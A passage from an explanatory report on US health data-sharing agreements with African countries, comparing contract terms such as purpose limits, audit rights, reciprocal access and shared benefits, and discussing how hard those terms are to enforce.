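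The effect on disease surveillance is also disputed. Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security for President Biden, told ProPublica that mistrust was leaving gaps in the response to Ebola, because five of the nine countries bordering the Democratic Republic of Congo had no agreement. That argument has weakened because South Sudan, Tanzania and Zambia have since signed, leaving only the Central African Republic and the Republic of the Congo without one.

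### Contract terms that would answer the objections

Most objections concern particular terms, and several countries have already negotiated better ones. The table compares what the agreements offer with terms that would go further.

| Term | What the agreements offer | What would answer the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Kenya and Uganda limit use to the health programmes and their audit | A list of every recipient, and a ban on use for policing, immigration, insurance or new products |
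| Audit rights | American auditors may inspect clinics and their data | The country's privacy regulator may inspect a log of every American login and suspend an account |
| Reciprocal access | None for specimens, according to Human Rights Watch | The country receives every result produced from its data, and American data on the same diseases |
| Shared benefits | Usually the right to buy a product after the United States has met its own needs | A guaranteed quantity at a fixed price, and credit in publications |

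Maleche and colleagues recommend several of these measures, including independent audits, public reports on how the data is used, and a barrier between health data and immigration or law enforcement. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer who campaigns on digital rights, asked ProPublica whether the United States could refuse someone a visa because of a health record, which a single sentence in the contract could prohibit.

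Data access should also end when the funding ends. Uganda's two extra years for reporting are defensible, but 25 years of data in return for five years of aid is not. Kenya has some protection because, according to People Daily, the United States may lose access if it cuts its funding. Penalties need limits as well. Under the template, a country that fails to share data can lose the whole agreement, including its HIV medicines. Uganda's memorandum requires both governments to first find the cause of a failure and agree on a remedy, with cuts only as a last resort.

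Even good terms are difficult to enforce. By its own terms, Uganda's memorandum is a set of non-binding intentions, and a Ugandan regulator has no power to search computers in Washington. A country that depends on the other party for medicine may also hesitate to report a violation. The most reliable protection is therefore to limit what leaves the country, as Zambia did with patients' records and specimens.

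A company could follow the same approach by running its fairness test inside a Zambian hospital and sending only the counts abroad. Zambia's government might accept this, since it has been willing to share programme data, although sharing figures with a donor that pays for HIV treatment is different from helping a company sell software. The company would have to offer something of its own in return, and should not be able to make anyone's medicine depend on whether Zambia agrees.
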